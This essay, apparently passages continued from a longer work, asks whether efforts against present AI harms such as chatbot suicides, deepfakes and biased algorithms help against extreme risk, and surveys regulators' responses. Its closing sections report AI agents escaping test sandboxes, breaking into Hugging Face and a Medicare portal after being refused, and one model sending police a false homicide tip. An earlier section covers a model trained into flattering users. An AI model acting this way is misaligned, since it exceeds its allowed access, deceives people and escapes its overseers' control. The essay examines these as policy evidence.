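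Climate change is the sceptics' main example of successful adaptation. In *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*, Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute writes that the world has warmed by almost 1.5°C in about a century, while deaths per person from extreme weather have fallen by a factor of 25 or more. Protection improved faster than the weather became more dangerous, so a growing hazard need not cause growing harm. But the warming was gradual and floods happen every year, so people had plenty of time to adapt and plenty of practice.

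The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a reason to expect AI's dangers to grow slowly too. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes him as saying that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. An AI designing a deadly virus, for instance, might have to wait weeks for laboratory results, however clever it was. Alexander answers that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last, and that at some point one will be more intelligent than people. This supports the claim that such a system will exist, but it doesn't show how quickly the system could turn intelligence into power.

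Small AI disasters may also help people estimate the chance of large ones. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters predict losses ranging from a thousand lives to 10% of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can observe the smaller losses, so they can check some of the forecasts. But a good record of predicting small disasters is useful evidence about extinction only if both have similar causes. Deaths from faulty medical software, for example, would reveal little about the chance that a system escapes human control.

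### How many failures society can survive

The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly failures become unrecoverable, and whether the lessons from earlier ones still apply by then. To illustrate why the speed matters with invented numbers, suppose the first serious AI failure has a 0.1% chance of being unrecoverable, and this chance doubles with each later failure. The tenth failure would then have about a 51% chance of being unrecoverable.

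| Serious failures so far | Chance that the latest one is unrecoverable | Chance of having survived them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 97% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 88% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 28% |

Society will almost certainly survive if it learns enough from five failures to prevent the rest, but it probably won't if it needs ten. Good institutions could reduce the number needed, because an agency that investigated every incident would learn more from each one. The capacity argument is therefore strong if danger grows gradually, even if the final stage is deadly.

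Now suppose instead that each of the first five failures has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity and the sixth has a 50% chance. Society would have just as many failures to learn from, and they would look reassuringly mild, but humanity would still face the 50% risk unless the lessons prevented the sixth failure. This is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because they think a system that could eventually win would wait until it was strong enough to do so.

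The calculation also assumes that lessons from early failures apply to later ones. If safety methods from one generation of AI kept working on the next without major changes, that would support Christiano's expectations, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky's. But even a long run of successes would come from systems people could still control, so it couldn't fully answer the worry about the first system they couldn't control.

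### Helping, and being the best way to help

Even if some lessons do carry over, Lewis's warning about suspicious convergence applies to both sides. Someone who has spent ten years auditing software for bias should be wary of concluding that bias audits are also the best protection against extinction. People who worry about superintelligence should be equally wary of claiming that a halt to frontier AI is the best way to protect teenagers from chatbots.

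Suppose some amount of direct work, such as a campaign for limits on frontier models, reduces existential risk by *B*, and the same effort spent on present harms reduces it by *t* × *B*. Work on present harms helps if *t* is above 0, but it is the better way to reduce existential risk only if *t* is above 1. If *t* is 0.2, for example, direct work reduces the risk five times as much. If work on present harms creates a false sense of security that outweighs its benefits, *t* is negative. Much of the dispute is between people who argue that *t* is above 0 and people who argue that it is below 1, and both may be right.

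Politics could push *t* above 1 even if little carries over from one law to another. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of passing a frontier AI law by 5 percentage points, or the chance of passing a chatbot law by 40. Suppose also that the chatbot law would give 20% as much protection against extinction as the frontier law. Then

*t* = 0.2 × 40/5 = 1.6,

and the chatbot campaign is the better choice. If the chatbot law gave only 5% as much protection, *t* would be 0.4. The campaigns would be equally good at 12.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the figure close to zero, because they think only a halt would work. In that case the chatbot law's better chance of passing would make almost no difference.

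Present harms also matter in themselves. A government could reasonably choose the chatbot law when *t* is 0.4 if it valued the teenagers' safety more than the extra reduction in existential risk it gave up. But it couldn't claim that the law was the best available protection against extinction.

In a 2013 talk, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future. Broad efforts improve society's general ability to deal with problems, for instance through better education or government. Targeted efforts address one danger, such as by searching for asteroids on course to hit Earth. Targeted work usually has a larger effect when people know what the danger is, but it may be wasted if they have guessed wrong. Broad work can help against dangers nobody has foreseen.

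Training officials to understand AI is fairly broad work, since they could respond to many kinds of AI problem. Developing a method for controlling a superintelligent system is targeted work, and years of experience with chatbots may contribute nothing to it. The case for broad work is therefore strongest for people who are very unsure how AI could cause a catastrophe and expect to have decades to prepare. It is much weaker for people who expect superintelligence within a few years, because newly trained officials might still be learning the job when it arrived.

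## How much present harm comes from the race

Harris attributes lawsuits, job losses and military AI to the same arms race. The best way to check this for present harms is to ask, for each one, what the organisation responsible would have done without competitors.

### Taking the competitors away

A harm counts as caused by the race if it would not have occurred, or would have been smaller, without competitive pressure. The test is to compare the actual organisation with one that has the same technology and the same wish for money, but no rival that would gain if it took longer or was more careful. If competition leads a company to rush out a product that injures 100 people, and a careful version would have injured 70, competition accounts for 30 of the injuries.

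This comparison has to assume the same technology with and without the race. Without any race, OpenAI might not have had a product like ChatGPT until years later, so in one sense the race caused every injury involving ChatGPT. That matters to someone who wants to slow AI development as a whole. But counting harm this way makes Harris's claim true of almost any harm from a recent AI product, and it doesn't show that the company would have behaved better without rivals.

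Any explanation of present harms also has to include the profit motive, because even a company without competitors earns more when people use its product for longer. "Race" can't cover every wish to save money, because the root-cause argument would then explain everything. Good evidence of a race would be a company choosing a launch date because of a rival's, or a manager rejecting a precaution because users might leave.

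The cases below usually involve competition for users. The race to build the most capable model matters in one of them, and competition between states matters in none, though military AI might be different.

### Chatbots released in a hurry

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the easiest case to connect with a race. Microsoft unveiled it on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced a rival chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer he wanted people to know that the company had made Google dance. Within days the chatbot had threatened users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Brauner and Chan blame this behavior on a rushed release. The New York Times later reported that, in an internal email the month after the launch, a Microsoft executive called it a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

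Microsoft found that the trouble came mainly in conversations of fifteen or more questions, and ten days after the launch it limited each conversation to five. The remedy was so simple that Microsoft would probably have found it with a few more weeks of testing, before anyone outside the company used the product. This harm passes the test, though it was fairly slight.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024, is harder to judge. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush through new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. They did the tests in a week, and the company had invited employees to the launch party before testing began. An OpenAI representative admitted the timing was "squeezed" but said a week was enough. His team had rehearsed beforehand, and the company's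 leaders had agreed to release an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming.

These tests covered catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon, and not how it would treat a distressed teenager. The episode is therefore better evidence that commercial deadlines can weaken precautions against extreme dangers than that such deadlines harm users. The Post's sources blamed the launch date but didn't say that a competitor was the reason for it.

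### Raine v. OpenAI

The claim that OpenAI launched GPT-4o early because of Google comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024, moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test it. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told Time that OpenAI had replaced months of testing with a week because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

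The lawyers' second allegation is about design. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines had required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. Five days before the launch, according to the complaint, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with an instruction to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and never "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers say OpenAI did this to keep people using the product. That is possible, but a company without rivals might have made the same change because it thought breaking off a conversation with a suicidal person was dangerous.

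OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It blames misuse and says that Raine should not have been using ChatGPT without a parent's consent (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release (NBC News, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). It also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Edelson replied that the company had ignored the evidence of a rushed launch.

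Both accounts are claims by parties to a lawsuit. Courts have let similar cases continue, but that doesn't settle the facts. For example, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an April 2026 ruling in which a federal judge decided only that one suit could proceed alongside a related one in state court.

Even if the family is right about Google, it doesn't follow that the race caused Raine's death, because longer testing might not have found the fault. The complaint alleges, based on inference from a later OpenAI document, that the company had tested GPT-4o with single questions and that the model had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI tested it in conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5%. Another six months of single-question tests would have missed this too. OpenAI also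 kept changing the model after the launch, so the version Raine was using in 2025 was probably slightly different from the one tested in May 2024.

On the other hand, a company in less of a hurry might have designed better tests. Microsoft's experience with Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model, had already shown in 2023 that long conversations were a weak point.

Blaming the race for Raine's death means believing that Google's event set the launch date, that the date cut short the relevant tests, that longer tests would have revealed the fault, and that fixing it would have saved him. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 24%. A verdict for the family wouldn't settle the question, because a jury can find that a product was defective without deciding why the company designed it that way.

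### The sycophantic update

OpenAI released the most notorious version of GPT-4o two weeks after Raine died, though people sometimes connect that version with his death. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with it. The company trains its models by rating their answers and making highly rated answers more likely. For this update, it added ratings from users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the user ratings and other changes together weakened the influence of the main rating, which had kept flattery in check. The resulting model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

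Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention competition, and a company without rivals could have made the same mistake, since it would also have wanted users to like its product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and attract billions of dollars from investors. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the investigation's finding that the company overruled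 the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had raised concerns about that spring's model.

The clearest evidence of a race comes from October of that year, when the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to The Decoder's account of the same investigation. The newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and one of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that competition for users can count against a safer product even after a company has built one, though it can't explain a decision made in April.

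### Permissive rules at Meta and xAI

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine, said the passages allowing this were mistakes and removed them. The number of children who had such conversations is not well established.

There is some evidence that competition played a part. That April, the Wall Street Journal had reported, citing unnamed employees, that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits on the chatbots because he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and didn't want to miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the employees are right, fear of losing users explains why Meta wanted engaging chatbots quickly, but not why the people who approved the rules thought sensual conversations with children were acceptable. A rule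 against those conversations would have driven away few adult users.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused harm on a much larger scale. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked it to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. After governments objected, X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

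xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, and in August 2025 it had introduced a "spicy" setting for making sexual content. This looks like an attempt to win users from larger rivals. It also fits the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that weaker competitors can have more reason to take risks. But Google and OpenAI were in the same race and had stricter limits, so competition can't be the whole explanation. Its owner's dislike of restrictions probably mattered as well. The users who asked for the images meant to humiliate people, and many could have found other software that did the same thing, though not built into a network where everyone would see the results.

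### Harms that needed no race

Public bodies, which had no competitors, have caused some of the worst harms from automated decisions. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the risk-scoring algorithm treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, which directed suspicion at immigrant families. But the algorithm could do so much damage only because officials applied the repayment rules so harshly. A parent who had made a small mistake on a form might have to repay a whole year's childcare support, and the same rules would have ruined the same families even if the government had been in no hurry. Politicians had demanded toughness after an earlier fraud case, and the courts accepted the harsh enforcement for years.

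Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used arithmetic so simple that it counts as AI only in the loosest sense. It took each benefit recipient's yearly income from tax office records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, had a yearly income of A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme therefore counted this person as having earned money while unemployed and owing a debt. The person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

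The motive was to save money. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that officials had gone ahead despite early legal advice that using averaging this way would require a new law. Robodebt's central error was a decision by the government about its own records. Harris could reply that companies sell automation to governments and exaggerate what it can do, which may be true in other cases.

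The American health algorithm is a commercial product, so competition could have caused its error. But the error came from using past spending as a measure of need, and designers without competitors would have found that just as convenient, because every insurer records spending. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They calculated that removing this gap would raise the proportion of Black patients among those the algorithm automatically selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

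Wrongful arrests after facial recognition also result from a familiar police mistake, ending the investigation too early. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches, after software matched a blurred image from a shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. The only witness to identify him was a security contractor who had watched the recording but hadn't seen the theft itself. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can't arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Competition between suppliers may even reduce such errors, because police forces have reason to prefer more accurate software.

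The race's link to fraud is less clear. Criminals have used AI products to imitate the voices of elderly people's relatives, and Harris blames those products on the pressure to be first to market. Companies sometimes publish free models to win users from their rivals, so the race probably increases the supply of such tools. But academics and hobbyists publish them too, and a criminal who has already downloaded a voice-cloning program could keep using it even if every company stopped racing.

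### What counts of incidents can show

Selected cases can't show what share of all present harm comes from the race. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, and some classify them by cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to label reported incidents by who or what caused them, whether anyone intended the harm, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. About half of the incidents were intentional. Making deepfake videos was the most common purpose of the systems involved, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reports. The share of incidents that people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a system's lack of ability or reliability fell.

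These figures are some evidence against the claim that the race is the main cause, since in half of the incidents somebody wanted to do harm. But the figures cover the intent of the person who misused the system, not why the developer made misuse so easy, and both matter in the case of Grok.

Only 2% of the incidents happened before release, but developers' decisions before release can still cause harm later. If a company skips a test in March and the product injures someone in June, the injury counts as happening after release.

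The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has no label for whether a company was under competitive pressure. It applies MIT's categories and also has a scheme for classifying the technical failures behind an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that this scheme relates a failure to the system's goals and methods. An editor could use it to record that a chatbot flattered its users because of how the company had trained it. But the editor would need internal emails or testimony to record that the company released the chatbot early because of competition from Google, and such evidence usually comes out only in lawsuits or leaks.

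The counts also depend on what people report. A fake video of a politician is public as soon as someone posts it, while a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never know that an algorithm made the decision. One entry can be a single fake video or a scheme like Robodebt that harmed hundreds of thousands of people, so half of the incidents does not mean half of the harm. A rise in the share of deepfakes could mean that other harms are becoming rarer, or just that deepfakes are increasing faster or attracting more attention.

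The cases support a narrower claim than Harris's. Competition for users probably makes consumer chatbots less safe, but it explains little of the harm from automated government decisions, arrests or fraud. This weakens the first half of the root-cause argument, that one cause lies behind both present harms and existential risk. The race could still be the main source of existential risk even if it causes only a small part of present harm, and the rushed tests of GPT-4o are a reason to take that possibility seriously. But if so, ending the race would leave most of these victims unprotected, and we would learn little from their cases about how to end it.

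Even where competition contributed, a fairly ordinary precaution would probably have prevented the harm, and a law could have required it of every competitor.

| Case | Most likely cause | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Early release in the race for users | Testing long conversations, or limiting their length |
| GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests, 2024 (squeezed, with no known harm) | A fixed launch date, allegedly set to beat Google | A minimum testing period for every developer |
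| Death of Adam Raine, 2025 | Disputed in court | If the family is right, safeguards that hold up in long conversations |
| Sycophantic update, 2025 | Training on users' approval, with no test for flattery | A sycophancy test that could block a release |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Poor internal standards, perhaps with pressure to catch up | A ban on romantic conversations with children |
| Grok's sexual images, 2026 | Deliberate misuse of a permissive product | Blocking sexualised edits of real people |
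| Dutch benefits scandal | Harsh repayment rules and biased risk scores | Proportionate penalties and a proper appeal |
| Robodebt | Cost-cutting by unlawful averaging | Checking what people earned each fortnight |
| Health algorithm | Past spending used as a measure of need | Comparing scores with patients' actual illnesses |
| Arrest of Robert Williams | Police reliance on a weak match | Independent evidence before any arrest |
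| Voice-cloning fraud | Deliberate crime | Checks and delays on unusual payments |

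## Whether rules and agencies built for present harms have been used against extreme risks

By late 2026 there was enough evidence to start testing the capacity argument on AI itself. If the argument is right, some of the legal powers, staff and procedures that governments use on frontier developers should have come from earlier work on deepfakes, biased decisions or chatbots. Some apparent examples don't count. A lawyer who uses a consumer-protection law from the 1930s against an AI laboratory may not be drawing on anyone's experience with chatbots. A statute that covered both present harms and extreme risks from the start isn't evidence that work on one led to work on the other.

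### A product-safety law that grew

The European Union's AI Act is the closest example of a law built for present harms being extended to extreme risks. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a product-safety law that would ban a few uses of AI and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software for hiring staff or deciding who gets benefits. ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties extend to chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and to AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after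 rogue AI agent hacks*.

Europe would probably not have had binding rules for such models by 2026 if negotiators had not already had a draft law to add them to. France, Germany and Italy were still resisting the rules in November 2023, and they would have found a separate bill easier to block than one chapter of a law that everyone expected to pass.

But the negotiators were using an unfinished bill, and nobody had yet enforced any part of it. Enforcement has since happened in the reverse of the order the capacity argument describes. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start the same day, but in July an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built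 into products such as medical devices. European officials are therefore supervising the most powerful models before they have any practice applying the Act's duties to hiring software.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2026. The ban came less than a year after the Grok scandal, which supports Tokson and colleagues' point about amending existing laws. But having a law in place makes it easier to weaken the rules as well as to add to them. Under the same amendment, people wrongly rejected for a job by a high-risk system must wait another sixteen months for the Act's protection.

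When the AI Office opened in February 2024, it planned to have about 100 staff. Only 20 would move from the Commission's digital department, and the other 80 would be national experts and contract staff (CursDeGuvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*). These figures don't show what the 20 had worked on before.

The Office's procedures support the argument better. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, which copyright holders need to find out whether a company used their work. Officials used the same legal tool for copyright and for the safety of advanced models, so what they learn about evasive answers in one case should help in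 the other. If a developer's answers fall short, the Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

### Two kinds of American law

California's laws on present and extreme AI harms developed separately. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Two weeks earlier he had signed SB 53, which covers frontier models. Companies report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention under SB 243 and to its Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, so neither agency builds up knowledge from both laws.

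SB 53 grew out of an earlier attempt to deal with extreme risk, not out of rules on chatbots or deepfakes. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo an outside audit every year, and keep a means of shutting their models down. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative, and their report became the basis of SB 53 (A&O Shearman's *California Adopts Landmark AI Law* (2025)). SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Its fullest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

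*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits the frontier law, SB 53, with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, is the first in the country to require third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Illinois already had laws against present harms. It has restricted companies' use of fingerprints and face scans since 2008, and in 2025 it banned AI systems from providing therapy. But the annual audits in SB 315 are much more like those in SB 1047 than like anything in these earlier laws.

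At least one of California's experts on frontier models also came to the subject directly. *Trust but Verify* had a co-author at Oxford who has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 fit the capacity argument more closely. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with a way for the public to report misconduct. Auditors on such a register could move between auditing hiring software and auditing frontier models. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and that developers with a certificate get some protection against injury lawsuits. The bills show that legislators had considered a shared profession of auditors, but they aren't evidence that one would work.

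### Britain's direct approach

Britain built expertise on extreme risks without first governing ordinary ones. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on frontier AI, and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute recruited researchers from AI companies and universities, and within about a year was testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

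In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An institute built for extreme risks was therefore also applying its skills to present harms such as fraud and child abuse. Under the capacity argument, skills should move the other way, from present harms to extreme risks.

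The British case weakens the premise that such institutions take years to build, at least for expertise, because a government that pays well can hire good researchers quickly. But hiring doesn't provide legal authority, and the institute has very little. It tests models only with developers' agreement. If a developer refused, the institute could complain, but it couldn't demand the model or stop a release. Countries that had spent years passing AI laws might therefore still have an advantage when something went wrong.

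### The break-ins of 2026

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.

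OpenAI's review uncovered an older case in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. More cases followed in the autumn, including one in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

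Public bodies learned of these incidents in different ways and relied on different powers.

| Public body | How it learned | Power it relied on | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the July disclosures in advance; it read about some other cases in the press | The AI Act | Requested information in August and asked further questions on 6 November |
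| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 did not require a report on Hugging Face | SB 53 | Told legislators on 10 August that the break-in fell below the law's threshold |
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Public disclosures | Consumer-protection and data-privacy law | Told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records |
| California attorney general | Involved "since the start", by his own account | Unfair-competition and public-nuisance law | Opened an investigation and sued on 16 November |
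| Federal Trade Commission | Its probe began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in | Law on unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | An email from OpenAI, twelve weeks after the breach | None; OpenAI volunteered the information | Took the portal offline on 15 September |

California wrote SB 53 for dangers of this type, but the law did not require OpenAI to report this incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Dangerous deception by a model also counts, but only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were in the middle of one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI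 Law* points out that nobody in government knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. This defeats much of the law's purpose, which Ziosi describes as largely to produce evidence for later policy.

Outside investigators examined the break-in only because OpenAI let them. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregularities in May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have had to accept those terms.

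Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He said so while running for Congress, but the bill's text supports him. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants the legislature to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). If the legislature does so, it will have improved a frontier law after a warning. That would be good evidence that legislatures can expand laws, but no evidence that they expand chatbot laws into frontier laws.

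The EU's AI Act has a similar gap because it is based on product-safety law, which mostly concerns goods on the market. The Act exempts research and testing before a model is on sale. This works for ordinary products, which can't hurt the public until they are sold, but an AI agent can leave the laboratory by itself. Some legal experts therefore think that the Act does not cover the break-ins, while a Commission official argues that it begins to apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the experts are right, the Act does not cover the most dangerous models during their first months, while they are still in the laboratory.

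The Commission has learned more than California's emergency office did. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted in November that it lacked an overall picture, and said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She has also called on a panel of independent scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. When that article appeared, the Commission had sent only requests for information.

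### An email to the Medicare agency

Australia had no AI law that required OpenAI to report anything, so people who work on ordinary cybersecurity handled the Medicare case. Documents the government released in November show what they did, almost hour by hour (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the address Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier that year, did not hear of the incident until 19 September. A minister's adviser suggested telling the institute, "as we will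 get asked when they were advised".

The ordinary procedure worked, though slowly. Somebody read the email, checked the claim and fixed the security hole. But cybersecurity staff judge an incident mainly by what the intruder took or damaged, and by that standard this one was trivial. For anyone worried about extreme risk, the important fact was that an AI agent had met a refusal and found a way round it without being asked to. A rating of "low" does not record this, and the minister's briefing said that the breach had no regulatory implications. The officials assessed the breach as their experience had taught them to, not carelessly. People who doubt that lessons from present harms carry over to extreme risks would expect this.

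At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting, which the government is considering. By then, the company had told the state of New South Wales about a newer incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but the disclosure still depended on the company's goodwill.

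### From chatbot deaths to rogue agents

The clearest link between present harms and frontier models is the work of the attorneys general, the chief lawyers of the American states. In August 2025 Rob Bonta of California and 44 other attorneys general wrote to twelve AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). A few days later Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about deaths that families and news reports had linked to ChatGPT. The two had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a for-profit company, and The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) noted that they could complicate or even halt the plan.

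They eventually let it go ahead. In return, Bonta required a binding agreement with security commitments, including a committee inside OpenAI to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying Politico. The committee evidently didn't prevent the break-in. But by then Bonta's office had spent a year dealing with OpenAI's lawyers over safety, and had a formal agreement to judge the company's conduct by. It had also begun to hire its own AI experts, if the unsigned blog The Criterion AI is right.

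Other states used the same contacts. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the fifteen attorneys general who told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Iowa and Pennsylvania had both signed the chatbot letter a year earlier. Pennsylvania described the new case as though it were about a product sold to consumers. It announced its part under the heading "Fraud Protection & Consumer Alerts" and said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model.

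California is the first state to sue OpenAI over the break-in, though eight others had sued the company a month earlier over ChatGPT's effects on users (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and created a public nuisance. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

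The case has already given California's consumer lawyers a figure that the state's frontier law had not required anyone to report. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The lawyers say they still don't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered their detailed questions (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

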